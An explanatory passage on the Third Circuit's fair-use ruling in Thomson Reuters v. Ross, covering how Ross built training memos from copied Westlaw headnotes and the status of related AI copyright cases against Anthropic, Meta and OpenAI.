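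*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Ross trained its system. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based the questions on Westlaw's *headnotes*, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes that the contractors had copied. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, but the court still found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used them to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million public opinions, and the court held that copying is not justified when it is merely easier rather than necessary.

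The decision doesn't settle the cases about chatbots. Ross's system only retrieved existing text, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where Alsup and Chhabria ruled. In February 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) thought judges were moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. It's unclear how far the Ross decision changes that, since a general-purpose model has many uses besides competing with the works it was trained on. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule against protecting an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

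Neither of the two California rulings has led to an appeal decision on fair use. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The authors suing Meta asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal early, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360. An end-of-July summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists no early appeal on fair use in that case and a trial scheduled on other issues. It also lists *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft as pending. When the Third Circuit ruled, no US appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use.
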